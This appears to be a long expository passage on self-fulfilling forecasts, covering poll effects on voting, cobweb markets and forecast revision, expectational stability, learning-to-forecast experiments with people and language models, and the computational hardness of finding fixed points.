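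Participants in these experiments usually choose right after seeing a poll and know little else, whereas real voters have weeks of other information and often a long-standing loyalty to a party. This probably makes the measured effects too large. However, a participant sees one poll once, while a real voter may see dozens. In *The Power of Polls*, Roy, Singh and Fournier (2021) started from the view that the effect of polls on voting was still uncertain. They combined ten experiments from six countries, in which they gave only some participants in simulated campaigns access to polls.

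### Opposite effects that cancel

Some of the disagreement may come from looking only at totals. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022) asked 1,007 Polish adults a month before the 2019 parliamentary election how they meant to vote, and asked them afterwards how they had voted. Two parties were clearly ahead in the polls, at about 40% and 25%.

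Of the participants who had intended to vote for a trailing party, 22.1% switched to a leading one, while 14.4% of the leading parties' supporters switched to a trailing one. Because the leading parties had started with more supporters, about 9.2% of the whole sample moved to a trailing party and only 7.9% moved to a leading one. Although more than a sixth of the participants switched, the leading parties' combined share fell by only 1.3 points (about one standard error), from 64.1% to 62.8%.

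If polls caused all this movement, and a combined figure of 50% for the leading parties would have moved nobody, the slope would be about −0.09. But Lammers and colleagues counted every switch between a leading and a trailing party, whatever the reason, so their data don't distinguish voters who reacted to polls from voters who changed their minds about, say, taxes. They acknowledge that some of these voters may not have been reacting to polls.

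Participants who did well on a quiz about Polish politics were less likely to switch to a leading party, and those who cared more about equality were more likely to switch to a trailing one. The wish to belong to a group had no detectable effect on either kind of switch. Lammers and colleagues infer that bandwagon voters mostly follow a rule of thumb that the majority is probably right, while underdog voters are concerned about fairness.

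They tested this with 202 Americans and 200 Europeans. Participants imagined electing a board member and learned that either 90% or 10% of the other voters shared their choice. Some read that they had forgotten details about the candidates, while others read that they had come to think it fair to include both candidates in important decisions. Participants then rated how likely they were to switch, and the researchers combined their answers into a score from 1 to 7.

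| Participants and instruction | Score if their candidate trailed | Score if their candidate led |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, forgotten details | 4.02 | 2.36 |
| Americans, fairness | 2.92 | 3.57 |
| Europeans, forgotten details | 3.74 | 2.40 |
| Europeans, fairness | 2.91 | 2.83 |

Forgetting produced a bandwagon effect in both groups. Thinking about fairness produced an underdog effect among the Americans but only removed the bandwagon effect among the Europeans. The fairness instruction came close to telling people what to do, so these experiments are better evidence that both reactions are possible than of how common either is.

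Lammers and colleagues also list earlier studies on both sides, and count a 1982 experiment by Ceci and Kain among those that found a larger underdog effect or no bandwagon effect. Two recent natural experiments also produced opposite results. In Brazil's 2018 presidential election, technical faults made some people vote after the first results were out, and these voters moved towards the leading candidates. In India, a ban on publishing polls took effect at different times in different states, and trailing parties did better where voters could see polls. Both findings may be right, because the Brazilian voters had seen real results rather than polls.

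Only the electorate's total response matters to a pollster. If half the electorate responds with a slope of 0.3 and the other half with a slope of −0.3, the response map is flat and the pollster can publish the survey result unchanged. This balance is fragile because a campaign can change the slope without making anyone more attentive to polls, for instance by persuading some underdog voters that the trailing candidate doesn't deserve their sympathy.

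### Rankings in French runoffs

Granzier and colleagues studied a much larger set of real votes, from 22,557 French parliamentary and local races between 1958 and 2017. If nobody wins one of these races outright, the top two candidates and any others who pass a threshold qualify for a second round a week later. The researchers compared candidates who had finished the first round almost level. Which of them came first was close to chance, so any difference between them in the second round should be an effect of the ranking.

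| First-round ranking | Increase in chance of winning | Increase in chance of staying in the race | Increase in vote share if the candidate stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, not second | 5.8 points | 5.6 points | 1.3 to 4.0 points |
| Second, not third | 9.9 points | 23.5 points | 4.0 to 14.7 points |
| Third, not fourth | 2.2 points | 14.6 points | 2.5 to 10.0 points |

The last column gives ranges because nobody can observe how the candidates who withdrew would have done. Much of the effect comes from parties, which often agree that the lower-placed of two allied candidates will drop out.

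Strategic voting and party agreements against a common opponent probably explain another part of the effect. When a third candidate had qualified and was within 2.5 points of the second, coming first increased the chance of winning by 15 points. Across all races with a third qualifier, the increase was about 5 points.

When only two candidates qualify, voters have no strategic reason to switch, yet coming first still added between 1.0 and 1.9 points to the vote. Granzier and colleagues attribute this to people who want to vote for a winner, but withdrawals could account for almost all of it. Near the tie, the second candidate dropped out of 1.8% of these races, leaving the first with 100% of the valid votes. If nobody switched and every remaining race ended 50–50, the paper's method would still give a range of about 0.9 to 1.8 points. The paper's averages fit this explanation, because candidates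 who narrowly came second and stayed in the race received 50.0% of the vote, so their opponents did too.

Races between finalists from different political camps are a cleaner test, because nobody close to a tie withdrew. Coming first added 0.2 percentage points to a candidate's vote share, with a standard error of 0.3, and raised the chance of winning by 4.9 points, just short of statistical significance. The researchers repeated the analysis on 4,075 races in 19 other countries. When only two candidates qualified there, coming first raised the chance of winning by 7.3 points and had little effect on withdrawals. A narrow first place therefore probably attracts some votes, but the French vote shares suggest it attracts very few.

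These effects are unlikely to come from voters learning which candidate is better. When two candidates are almost tied, their order gives practically no information about quality, and about four fifths of newspaper articles that reported results also mentioned the vote shares or how close the race was. The effect was no smaller for incumbents, whom voters already knew.

Because the candidates' vote shares were almost equal, these are effects of order alone. They correspond to an upward jump in the response map at 50% and don't measure its slope elsewhere. Suppose an electorate is exactly tied, and a poll naming one candidate as the leader adds 0.1 points to that candidate's vote. Publishing either 50.1% or 49.9% for a given candidate would then be accurate, even though the two forecasts name different winners.

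### Voting after the result is known

Turnout effects can be much larger. Before 2005, people in French territories in the Americas and Polynesia could vote in presidential elections after learning who had won. French television announced estimates as soon as the last mainland polling stations closed, when it was early afternoon in the Caribbean and morning in Polynesia. These estimates were usually within 0.3 points of each candidate's final result. A reform then moved voting in these territories to the day before the mainland voted.

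*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compares the western territories with the eastern ones, which had always voted before the result was known. Between the 2002 and 2007 elections, average turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the west and from 55% to 64% in the east. Morton and colleagues estimate that knowing the result had reduced turnout by about 11 points. Their estimates using other methods and comparison groups range from 6 to 18 points. The reform had no significant effect on parliamentary elections, in which the mainland vote doesn't decide who wins a territory's seats.

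*Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* finds a smaller effect from exit polls (surveys of people who have just voted) that foreign media published before French polling stations closed. Turnout in the second round of the presidential election fell by about 3 to 4 points after publication. The effect may be smaller partly because many people would already have voted by then.

Neither figure measures how a poll changes vote shares, because both sides may have lost voters equally. An ordinary poll also gives people less reason to stay at home than an almost certain result does. A poll showing a close race could increase turnout by persuading people that their votes might matter.

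Morton and colleagues also looked for a bandwagon effect by comparing the leader's margin on the mainland with the same candidate's margin in the western territories. Each extra point on the mainland was associated with a margin 1.18 points larger in the territories before the reform, and 4.04 points smaller after it. They interpret the change as evidence that voters had been following the mainland result, but can't tell whether people switched sides or the trailing candidate's supporters stayed at home.

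This evidence is weak. The estimate after the reform depends on only four election rounds, two in 2007 and two in 2012. Nicolas Sarkozy, a conservative, led both rounds in 2007, and François Hollande, a Socialist, led both in 2012 by smaller margins. If the territories preferred Hollande, the slope would be negative even if nobody reacted to a forecast. The two numbers also aren't slopes of a response map, because nobody varied the announced result while holding voters' intentions fixed.

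### Where the slope could reach 1

For a national contest between two candidates, the evidence on balance suggests a slope well below 1. The French runoffs show almost no switching to a narrow leader, and the Polish totals barely moved. A slope close to 1 would also be easy to notice. With a slope of 0.9, a pollster who found 54% support and published it would see a vote of 57.6%, so polls would badly understate large leads in election after election. The experiments are less able to rule out a steep response because they don't measure it precisely.

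With more candidates, the slope can be much steeper. Suppose 40% of voters support candidate A, 30% prefer B and 30% prefer C. B's and C's supporters mainly want to stop A. If they all vote for whichever of the two is ahead in the published forecast, a forecast of 60% for B and nothing for C is accurate, and so is the reverse. If they vote for their favourites when the forecast shows B and C tied, a forecast of 40%, 30% and 30% is also accurate, and A wins. Real voters coordinate less fully, but Granzier and colleagues note that models of strategic voting generally have several equilibria in which two candidates share most of the votes.

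Thresholds for seats have a similar effect. Suppose a party needs 5% of the vote to enter parliament and 6% of voters want to support it, but a third of those supporters will abandon it if a forecast puts it below the threshold. Forecasts of 6% and 4% would then both be accurate, but the party would win seats only if the forecast were 6%.

Party primaries are another likely exception, because voters often know little about the candidates and can switch without changing party. Morton and colleagues describe a study of the 2008 Democratic primary in California, where some small precincts had to vote entirely by post. Compared with precincts where people could choose when to vote, candidates who had withdrawn before election day did better in these precincts, and Barack Obama, whom Morton and colleagues call the front-runner, did worse. Late information evidently affected votes, although news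 of a withdrawal is a much better reason to switch than a poll result.

### Forecasts of a candidate's chances

News organisations increasingly publish a candidate's probability of winning alongside the expected vote share. In experiments, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, found that such forecasts made people more certain of the outcome, confused many of them and reduced turnout. According to the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, a probability can give the impression of a more decisive win than a vote share does. For example, a candidate expected to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 2 points, has an 84% chance of winning, and someone who mistakes the 84% for a vote share will expect a landslide.

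Probability forecasts can also have a steep response map even when they move few votes. With a standard error of 2 points, each extra point of expected vote in a close race adds almost 20 points to the probability of winning. If raising the announced probability by 10 points adds half a point to the vote, the probability of winning rises by about 10 points, so the slope of the response map is 1. The following table assumes that the race is tied when the forecaster announces 50%.

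| Vote gained per 10 points of announced probability | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 50% |
| 0.6 points | 14%, 50% and 86% |
| 0.8 points | 3%, 50% and 97% |
| 1.0 points | 1%, 50% and 99% |

With a gain of 0.6 points, announcing that a candidate has an 86% chance of winning adds only about 2 points to the candidate's vote share, but in a tied race that is enough to make 86% the right probability. Evidence that polls hardly affect vote shares therefore doesn't rule out that several different forecasts of who will win could each be accurate if announced.

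The same arithmetic applies to prediction markets, whose prices are often read as probabilities. Rothschild and Malhotra suggest that published market probabilities may affect people as polls do, but the experiment described above varied reported levels of support, not market probabilities.

Lower turnout could also rule out one of the accurate forecasts in the table. Westwood and colleagues found that forecasts were especially prominent in media with liberal audiences. Suppose that only the liberal candidate's supporters see the forecast, and that they are more likely to stay at home the more certain the result looks, whoever is ahead. The liberal candidate's chance of winning is then highest after a forecast of 50% and falls as the forecast moves away from 50% in either direction. If the effect is as strong as in the second row of the table, forecasts of 14% and 50% for the liberal candidate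 are still accurate, but 86% is not, because announcing it would keep the candidate's supporters at home.

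## What happens when a forecast is revised repeatedly

A forecaster who doesn't know the response map can still see the result of each announcement and use it to correct the next one. These corrections can lead to an accurate forecast or away from it, depending mainly on the slope of the response map at that forecast and on how much of each error the forecaster corrects.

### The cobweb model

The classic example is a farm market like the earlier one for wheat, in which farmers plant according to a forecast price and the harvest sets the actual price. Ezekiel (1938) summarised the theory of such markets in *The Cobweb Theorem*. According to the history *Cobweb theory market stability and price expectations*, he traced it to three economists who worked it out independently in 1930, in Italy, the Netherlands and the United States. The name comes from the supply and demand graph, on which a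 line through successive prices and quantities looks like a cobweb.

Suppose buyers want 100 − p tonnes of a crop when the price is p dollars, and farmers grow 10 tonnes plus 1.5 tonnes for every dollar of the forecast price. After a forecast of p, the price that sells the whole harvest is

f(p) = 100 − (10 + 1.5p) = 90 − 1.5p.

The only self-consistent forecast is $36, which leads farmers to grow 64 tonnes.

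If the forecast is $30, farmers grow 55 tonnes and the price is $45. Plain revision means announcing the latest price as the next forecast. A forecast of $45 produces a price of $22.50, and the following prices are $56.25, $5.63 and $81.56. Each price is 1.5 times as far from $36 as the one before, and on the opposite side. After a forecast of $81.56, farmers grow 132 tonnes, more than buyers would take even for free, so the price falls to zero. From then on, the price alternates between $90 and zero.

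The swings die out if farmers respond less strongly to the forecast. Suppose they grow 46 + 0.5p tonnes, so that f(p) = 54 − 0.5p. The accurate forecast is still $36, but repeated revision from $30 now gives $39, $34.50, $36.75 and $35.63. If they grow 28 + p tonnes, f(p) = 72 − p, and the price alternates between $42 and $30 forever, like the wheat price that alternated between $40 and $80. Ezekiel called the three patterns divergent, convergent and continuous fluctuation.

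### The stability test

Let p* be an accurate forecast, and suppose the response map is a straight line with slope s. If a forecast differs from p* by e, its result differs from p* by s × e. After n plain revisions the difference is sⁿ × e, which shrinks toward zero if s is between −1 and 1 and grows in size if s is outside that range. The forecasts stay on one side of p* if s is positive and alternate between the two sides if s is negative.

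*Cobweb Theorems with Production Lags and Price Forecasting* gives the classical condition that demand must be more elastic than supply for a cobweb market to settle. This is the same test, because s is minus the slope of supply divided by the slope of demand, both measured in tonnes per dollar.

A curved response map is almost straight close to p*, so its slope at p* determines what happens to forecasts that start nearby, unless the slope is exactly 1 or −1. In those cases, the result depends on the curvature. This test applies only to forecasts that start close to p*, but it needs only the slope at that point, while Banach's theorem requires a limit on the map's steepness everywhere.

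### Revising part of the way

A forecaster can also correct only part of each error. In partial revision, the forecast after p is

(1 − w)p + w f(p),

where w is the fraction of the error that the forecaster corrects. This formula has the same fixed points as f, but its slope at a fixed point is 1 − w(1 − s) instead of s. If s is below 1, small errors shrink as long as w is greater than 0 and less than 2/(1 − s). In the original market s is −1.5, so partial revision converges for any w between 0 and 0.8.

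| Fraction w | Slope of the revision | Forecasts after $30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | $31.50, $32.63, $33.47 |
| 0.4 | 0 | $36, $36, $36 |
| 0.6 | −0.5 | $39, $34.50, $36.75 |
| 0.8 | −1 | $42, $30, $42 |
| 1 | −1.5 | $45, $22.50, $56.25 |

With w = 0.4, the first revision is exactly $36, because 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 45 = 36. For any straight line with slope s, w = 1/(1 − s) gives the fixed point in one revision, but the forecaster has to know the slope to choose this w.

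Partial revision can reach the accurate forecast for any contrarian response, however steep, if w is small enough. For the audience whose response falls with a slope of −50 between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, w must be below about 0.04. Partial revision can also help when there are several outcomes. In the three-candidate race where plain revision of 70%, 20% and 10% cycles, correcting half of each error gives 40%, 45% and 15%, then 27.5%, 42.5% and 30%. Each revision halves the distance to the accurate forecast of one third each.

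Moving the forecast only part of the way towards the result can't help when s is greater than 1. The slope of the revision is then 1 + w(s − 1), which exceeds 1 for every positive w. The result lies on the same side of p* as the forecast but further away, so any step towards it moves the forecast away from p*. A smaller w only slows this movement. To reach p*, the forecaster would have to move in the opposite direction from the result, which makes no sense unless they already know that s is greater than 1.

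Some methods of training a predictor amount to partial revision. Oesterheld and colleagues consider repeated gradient descent, in which a forecaster changes its forecast p slightly to improve the expected score, treating the current probability f(p) as fixed, and then repeats this with the new probability. With the quadratic scoring rule, the direction of improvement is 2(f(p) − p), so each step moves the forecast part of the way to f(p).

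### The two basins of the bank-run map

The slope of the bank-run map at each of its three accurate forecasts is 1 minus 1.5 times the product of that forecast's differences from the other two. The slope is 1 − 1.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.4 at 0.1, 1 − 1.5 × 0.5 × (−0.3) = 1.225 at 0.6, and 1 − 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64 at 0.9. The forecasts of 10% and 90% are therefore stable, and the forecast of 60% is unstable.

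Suppose one newspaper starts by announcing 59% and another starts with 61%, and both use plain revision.

| Number of revisions | Forecast after starting at 59% | Forecast after starting at 61% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 61% |
| 6 | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| 12 | 47.6% | 70.0% |
| 18 | 21.1% | 82.4% |
| 24 | 10.1% | 89.1% |

Forecasts that start below 60% converge to 10%, and those that start above 60% converge to 90%. These two ranges are the basins of attraction. Revision can't move a forecast from one to the other, because a forecast on either side of 60% always leads to a probability on the same side. Partial revision has the same basins but takes longer to converge.

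Stable and unstable forecasts also alternate for other smooth maps. Where the graph crosses the diagonal from above, its slope is normally below 1, and partial revision can reach that forecast if the steps are small enough. Where it crosses from below, its slope is normally above 1, and partial revision can't reach the forecast. Because the two kinds of crossing alternate, a smooth map with three crossings has two forecasts that revision can reach.

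A real newspaper would see only how many banks had runs. If it announced 59% for 250 banks, the true probability would be 58.8%, but there would be about a one in three chance that more than 60% of them had runs. If the newspaper then used the observed share as its next forecast, it would cross into the other basin by luck. Correcting only part of the error would reduce this risk, because each batch of banks would move the forecast less.

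### Muth's forecasters who know the model

In the cobweb model, farmers are wrong every year in a predictable way and never notice. The American economist John Muth objected to this in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961). He proposed that firms' expectations are essentially the predictions of the relevant economic theory, and called such expectations rational. Farmers who know that an expected price of p leads to an actual price of 90 − 1.5p can set the two prices equal and expect $36 from the start, so they have nothing to revise.

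Muth argued that if a theory predicted prices much better than firms did, an insider could make money by speculating, running a firm or selling forecasts. These opportunities disappear only when firms' average expectation matches the theory. A public prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense would then have no substantial effect unless it contained inside information, because firms would already be acting on the same expectation. Muth didn't claim that farmers solve equations or that they all expect the same price.

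Muth also identified a case in which partial revision is best. Suppose a new seed permanently adds 10 tonnes to the harvest, so the price becomes 80 − 1.5p and the accurate forecast becomes $32. Farmers who still expect $36 see a price of $26. If they know the slopes of supply and demand but not the size of the change, their best response is to correct 40% of their error, which takes them to $32 in one step. He derived this weight, 1/(1 − s), for markets in which every shock to supply is permanent. When shocks last only one season, the best forecast is the equilibrium price, and farmers should ignore the latest error.

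The evidence Muth cites fits his theory better than it fits plain revision. In a cobweb market, a forecast below the equilibrium price leads to a price above it, so expectations and results should move in opposite directions. Several studies of firms' reported expectations found that the two moved in the same direction. Plain revision should also produce a price peak about every second harvest, but Muth reports that peaks for several commodities were usually more than three production periods apart. He treats these cycle lengths cautiously, because shocks that last several seasons can lengthen a cycle.

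Forecasting from a model of the market may cost more than reusing last year's price. In *A Rational Route to Randomness*, Brock and Hommes (1997) study a cobweb market in which people choose among forecasting rules according to how well each has performed. If the better rule is expensive, people have little reason to pay for it once the price has settled, because last year's price is then just as good a forecast. But if enough of them return to the cheap rule and the price responds strongly to their forecasts, it starts to swing again.

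Muth's answer also works only if there is one fixed point, as in his linear market. The bank-run map has three accurate forecasts, so even depositors who know the whole map can't tell which one to expect.

### Expectational stability

In *Adaptive Learning and Expectational Stability*, Evans and Honkapohja (1992) address two questions that rational expectations leave open: how people can reach such expectations if they don't start with them, and which solution an economy will follow if there are several. They treat people as statisticians who estimate a forecasting rule from past data and update it as new data arrive.

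In the simplest case, farmers expect the average of all past prices. If the first forecast in the original market is $30, the price is $45, so the second forecast is $45 and the price is $22.50. The average of these prices is $33.75, so the next price is $39.38, and the two after that are $36.56 and $36.21. The market settles even though plain revision would make the swings grow. Each new price has less effect on the average than the one before, so averaging is a form of partial revision in which w falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Averaging also smooths out random shocks.

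When w becomes very small, the revisions approach a continuous movement,

dp/dτ = f(p) − p,

where τ is a notional time that counts the revisions. A fixed point is expectationally stable, or E-stable, if this movement returns to it after a small error. For a forecast just above p*, that requires f(p) to be below p, so the slope of f at p* must be below 1. There is no lower limit. The cobweb price of $36 is therefore E-stable at a slope of −1.5 or even −50, and the bank-run forecasts of 10% and 90% are E-stable while 60% isn't.

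The lecture slides *Adaptive Learning* apply the same idea to rules that use other information, such as the weather. When people believe that prices follow a formula with certain coefficients, acting on this belief makes prices follow a formula with different coefficients. The response map goes from believed coefficients to actual ones, and rational expectations are its fixed point. According to the slides, E-stability has been a reliable guide to whether statistical learning converges in a wide range of models. Evans and McGough (2023), in *Social learning and expectational stability*, find that the same condition applies in a simple model of social learning, although people in the model can take an extremely long time to leave an unstable fixed point.

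Evans and Honkapohja (1994), in *Learning, convergence, and stability*, mention E-stability as one of several criteria for choosing among multiple equilibria. For the bank, it rules out 60% but doesn't determine whether the forecast ends at 10% or 90%, which depends on where the revisions start.

### Forecasting experiments

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1986 that claims about stability should be testable by experiment. In learning-to-forecast experiments, participants repeatedly predict a price that depends on their predictions, and earn more money for more accurate predictions.

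Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, divided 78 people, mostly students, into 13 groups of six. Each group forecast a price for 50 periods. Participants saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the pricing formula or anyone else's forecasts. With m as the group's average forecast, the price was

- (20/21)(123 − m) in six groups with negative feedback, like a farm market
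- (20/21)(m + 3) in seven groups with positive feedback, like a market for shares.

Every price included a small random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. The accurate forecast was 60 in both designs, and the slopes were about −0.95 and 0.95. Plain revision would therefore reduce the forecast's distance from 60 by about 5% per period in both designs.

With negative feedback, prices swung widely at first but in most groups were close to 60 well before the tenth period. With positive feedback, participants' forecasts were close to one another almost immediately, but the price drifted slowly above and below 60 and in some groups hadn't settled by the end. Most participants' forecasts were within 5% of the actual price by period 4 with positive feedback, but not until period 8 with negative feedback. *The term structure of cross-sectional dispersion of expectations in a Learning-to-Forecast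 Experiment* (Colasante, Alfarano and Camacho-Cuena, 2018) confirmed that rational expectations describe prices well only under negative feedback.

Forecasters have little reason to correct a shared mistake under positive feedback, which explains much of this. If everyone forecasts 80, the price is about 79, so they all earn nearly the maximum. Under negative feedback the price is about 41, and nobody can overlook the error. Partial revision also works much better under negative feedback. Correcting half of each error removes 97.5% of the distance to 60 in one step when the slope is −0.95, but only 2.5% when it is 0.95.

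Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, report that people in the positive-feedback groups added an average of 0.67 times the latest price change to their forecasts, while those in the negative-feedback groups ignored trends. The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found the same pattern. With negative feedback, GPT-4 took 10 to 15 periods to settle and GPT-3.5 took about 25. GPT-4 didn't settle under either kind of feedback when it could see its reasoning from only one earlier period.

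Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 language models in a related market with positive feedback, where today's price depends on forecasts of tomorrow's. The price is (m + 3)/1.05, so 60 is again an accurate forecast, but forecasts of a rising price can be accurate too. If everyone expects 70.5 tomorrow, today's price is 70, and every forecast on the path is correct if the distance from 60 keeps growing by 5% per period. Some models settled at 60, while others produced bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Markets that mixed models sometimes settled and sometimes had repeated bubbles, even with an identical set-up. Advanced models that predicted 60 among copies of themselves began to follow trends when placed among trend-followers. This could raise their profits but also make prices more volatile.

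Hennequin, Hommes and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Behavior in the Lab*, varied the strength of the feedback. Their 234 participants, again in groups of six, forecast the prices of two goods, and forecasts of 13 for both would prove accurate. In three versions, raising both forecasts by 1 raised both prices by 0.7, 0.95 or 1.1. By the stability test, prices should settle in the first two. They did settle at 0.7, where their average distance from 13 was 5% from period 11 onwards. At 0.95, prices kept swinging widely, and the average distance was 219%.

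Trend-following can account for this. Suppose everyone forecasts the latest price plus g times its latest change. If the slope s is between 0 and 1, price swings die out when s × g is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. Swings therefore grow when g exceeds about 1.05 at a slope of 0.95, or about 1.43 at a slope of 0.7. The average g in the earlier experiment was 0.67, which is too low to keep swings going, so lasting swings would need some stronger trend-followers or occasional wild forecasts. Hennequin and colleagues reproduced the difference with simulated forecasters who switch to whichever rule has recently done best. At a slope of 0.95, extrapolating a trend strongly gives good forecasts, so more forecasters do it and the trend continues.

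In another version with equally strong feedback, a higher forecast for one good lowered the other's price, so the two prices often moved in opposite directions. Participants seem to have taken both trends into account and therefore extrapolated less strongly. Prices were on average only 14% away from 13.

At 1.1, a forecast of 13 is accurate but unstable. The experimenters kept prices between 0 and 100, so forecasts of 0 and 100 were also accurate. Some groups ended up at 0 and others at 100, like the newspapers that started on either side of 60%, while the rest kept fluctuating. These groups also had more erratic members than the others. In one that seemed to have settled at 100, a participant entered a very low forecast, possibly out of boredom, and the price fell.

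## How hard it is to compute a self-consistent forecast

Repeated revision can fail to find an accurate forecast even when one exists. For the bank, the revisions never settle on 60%, and in a steep enough farm market they swing more and more widely. A forecaster with a good model of the audience can use other methods, because the model gives f(p) for any p before anyone announces that forecast. Each such calculation is one evaluation of the response map, and the difficulty of finding an accurate forecast depends mostly on how many evaluations it takes.

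### Bisection for a single number

When the forecast is a single probability and the map is continuous, bisection can find a self-consistent forecast. This is the same halving search used to prove the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem. Each evaluation of the map adds one binary digit to the answer, so twenty evaluations give an accuracy of one part in a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

Bisection uses only the sign of the gap f(p) − p, so the slope of the map doesn't matter. Plain revision would need about 1,375 rounds to reduce an error to a millionth of its initial size if the slope were 0.99, and it would never settle if the slope were −50.

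Bisection can also find unstable forecasts. For the bank-run map, the gap is negative at 30% and positive at 70%, so an accurate forecast lies between them. The gap is also negative at 50%, which narrows the interval to 50% to 70%, and the midpoint, 60%, is the unstable accurate forecast. The earlier search of the whole range ended at 10%, so the result depends on the starting interval. To be sure of finding every accurate forecast, the forecaster also has to know how steep the map can get, because the search could miss a narrow spike that crosses the diagonal between two tested forecasts.

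### Several forecasts that affect one another

Suppose a newspaper forecasts runs on two banks, and depositors at each bank react to both figures. We can plot each pair of figures as a point in a square and draw an arrow from it to the outcome that the forecast produces. The forecast is accurate if the arrow has zero length.

The arrows along the edges show which half of the square to keep, now that the sign of a single gap no longer does. Outcomes are probabilities too, so no arrow on the edge of the square points outwards, and the arrow makes one full turn over one trip around the edge. If a straight cut divides the square in two, the turns around the two halves add up to one, so the arrow must make a net turn around at least one half. That half contains an accurate forecast.

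To count the turns, the forecaster has to evaluate the map all along the cut. On a grid with n points to a side, the first cut takes about n evaluations. Later cuts are shorter, so the total is about 3n. With three banks, each cut is a flat sheet of about n² points, and with d banks, it has about n^(d−1) points.

Chen and Deng (2008), in *Matching Algorithmic Bounds for Finding a Brouwer Fixed Point*, turned this idea into an algorithm for any number of dimensions. On a sufficiently fine grid with n points along each of d dimensions, it needs at most 7n^(d−1) evaluations. For an accuracy of one part in a thousand, that limit is 7,000 evaluations for two banks and 7 million for three. At a million evaluations a second, a computer would need up to 81 days for five banks and up to about 200 trillion years for ten.

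### The 1989 lower bound

Perhaps a cleverer method could avoid this growth. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis (1989), in *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fix points*, proved that no method can if it learns about the map only by evaluating it. As Anagnostides and colleagues state the result, for three or more dimensions any such algorithm needs at least

c((1/ε − 10)L)^(d−2)

evaluations in the worst case. Here ε is the allowed distance between forecast and outcome, c is a fixed constant, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the gap, not of the map itself. When ε is small, each extra decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the bound by about 10^(d−2), and each extra dimension multiplies it by about L/ε. Chen and Deng later raised the exponent to d − 1 for any fixed number of dimensions, which matches their algorithm.

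The proof uses a map with a long path hidden inside the cube of forecasts. The map moves each forecast on the path a little further towards the far end, and it leaves a forecast unchanged only at that end. Evaluating the map elsewhere in the cube reveals almost nothing about where the end is. We can imagine an opponent who draws the path only as the searcher asks about it, and always gives the least helpful answer consistent with earlier answers.

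Choosing evaluations at random or running them in parallel does not avoid the bound. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (2021) considers searches that must choose evaluations in batches, as a forecaster might when running many simulations overnight. With a single batch, the number of evaluations grows as (1/ε)^d, which amounts to testing the whole grid. For three forecasts, the exponent falls from 3 with one batch to 2.25 with two and about 2.08 with three, but never below 2. The same bounds hold for randomized algorithms.

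### PPAD and the end of the line

These lower bounds treat the response map as a black box. A forecaster with a model of the public also has the model's code, and might learn more by studying the code than by running it. Nobody has proved that studying the code can't help. The evidence that it doesn't help much comes from a class of problems called PPAD, which *The Complexity of the Parity Argument* (1994) introduced.

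A problem called "end of the line" defines the class. It involves a huge collection of points, each with at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the points form separate lines and loops. A short program takes the name of any point and returns the points before and after it. Given one point where a line starts, the task is to find any other point where a line starts or ends.

Such a point must exist, because a line that starts has to end somewhere. The two obvious ways to find it are to follow the line from its known start or to check every point. But if the points' names are 100 binary digits long, there are about 10³⁰ points, and either method could take longer than anyone can wait.

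The walk through coloured rooms that proves Sperner's lemma is a search of this kind, where the rooms are the points and the doors are the arrows. Finding an approximate fixed point is therefore no harder than end of the line, apart from the modest work of translating it into that problem. Any problem that can be translated into end of the line in this way belongs to PPAD. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if end of the line can also be translated into it, so that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

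Finding a fixed point to a given accuracy is PPAD-complete. Roughgarden explains that the proof draws a line through a cube and builds a map that pushes forecasts along it, much as in the 1989 bound. In three dimensions the line can avoid crossing itself, and Chen and Deng later proved the result in two. These results require extremely fine accuracy, because with few quantities to forecast and coarse accuracy, checking evenly spaced points is quick. Aviad Rubinstein showed that with many quantities the problem remains PPAD-complete even if the average error is allowed to be a small fixed amount.

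Computing a Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-complete, even for two players. The problem is in PPAD because an equilibrium is a fixed point of a continuous map. To prove that it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, researchers design a game whose players must carry out the calculations of the end-of-the-line program step by step in every equilibrium.

### What PPAD-hardness implies

PPAD-hardness is evidence, but not proof, that a problem has no fast algorithm. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, concedes that it is weaker evidence than NP-hardness, the usual sign that a problem is intractable. NP consists of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Thousands of problems are known to be as hard as any in NP, but only a handful were known to be PPAD-complete when he wrote. If every problem in NP had a fast algorithm, so would every problem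 in PPAD, but the reverse may not be true. The reasons to think PPAD is hard are that no one knows how to shortcut an arbitrary program, and that more recent proofs show PPAD is hard if certain strong cryptographic assumptions hold.

A proof of NP-hardness instead is unlikely because an equilibrium always exists. Suppose someone could quickly turn any logical formula into a game whose equilibria all showed whether the formula had a solution. If the formula had no solution, any equilibrium of its game would be a short proof of that. Complexity theorists consider it almost as unlikely that every formula without a solution has a short proof that it has none as that every problem in NP has a fast algorithm.

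Hardness results of this kind also concern the worst case. Assuming PPAD is hard, no fast method works for every map, where "fast" means that the running time grows polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A method may still be fast for nearly all the maps that come up in practice. Herbert Scarf, who devised the first practical algorithm for fixed points in the 1960s, expected its typical running time to grow only polynomially, according to *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fixed points*, an earlier conference version of the 1989 work. Roughgarden cautions, however, that hard two-player games aren't isolated cases. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm that finds exact equilibria is fast on average, even after small random changes to the payoffs.

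### Performative prediction just above the threshold

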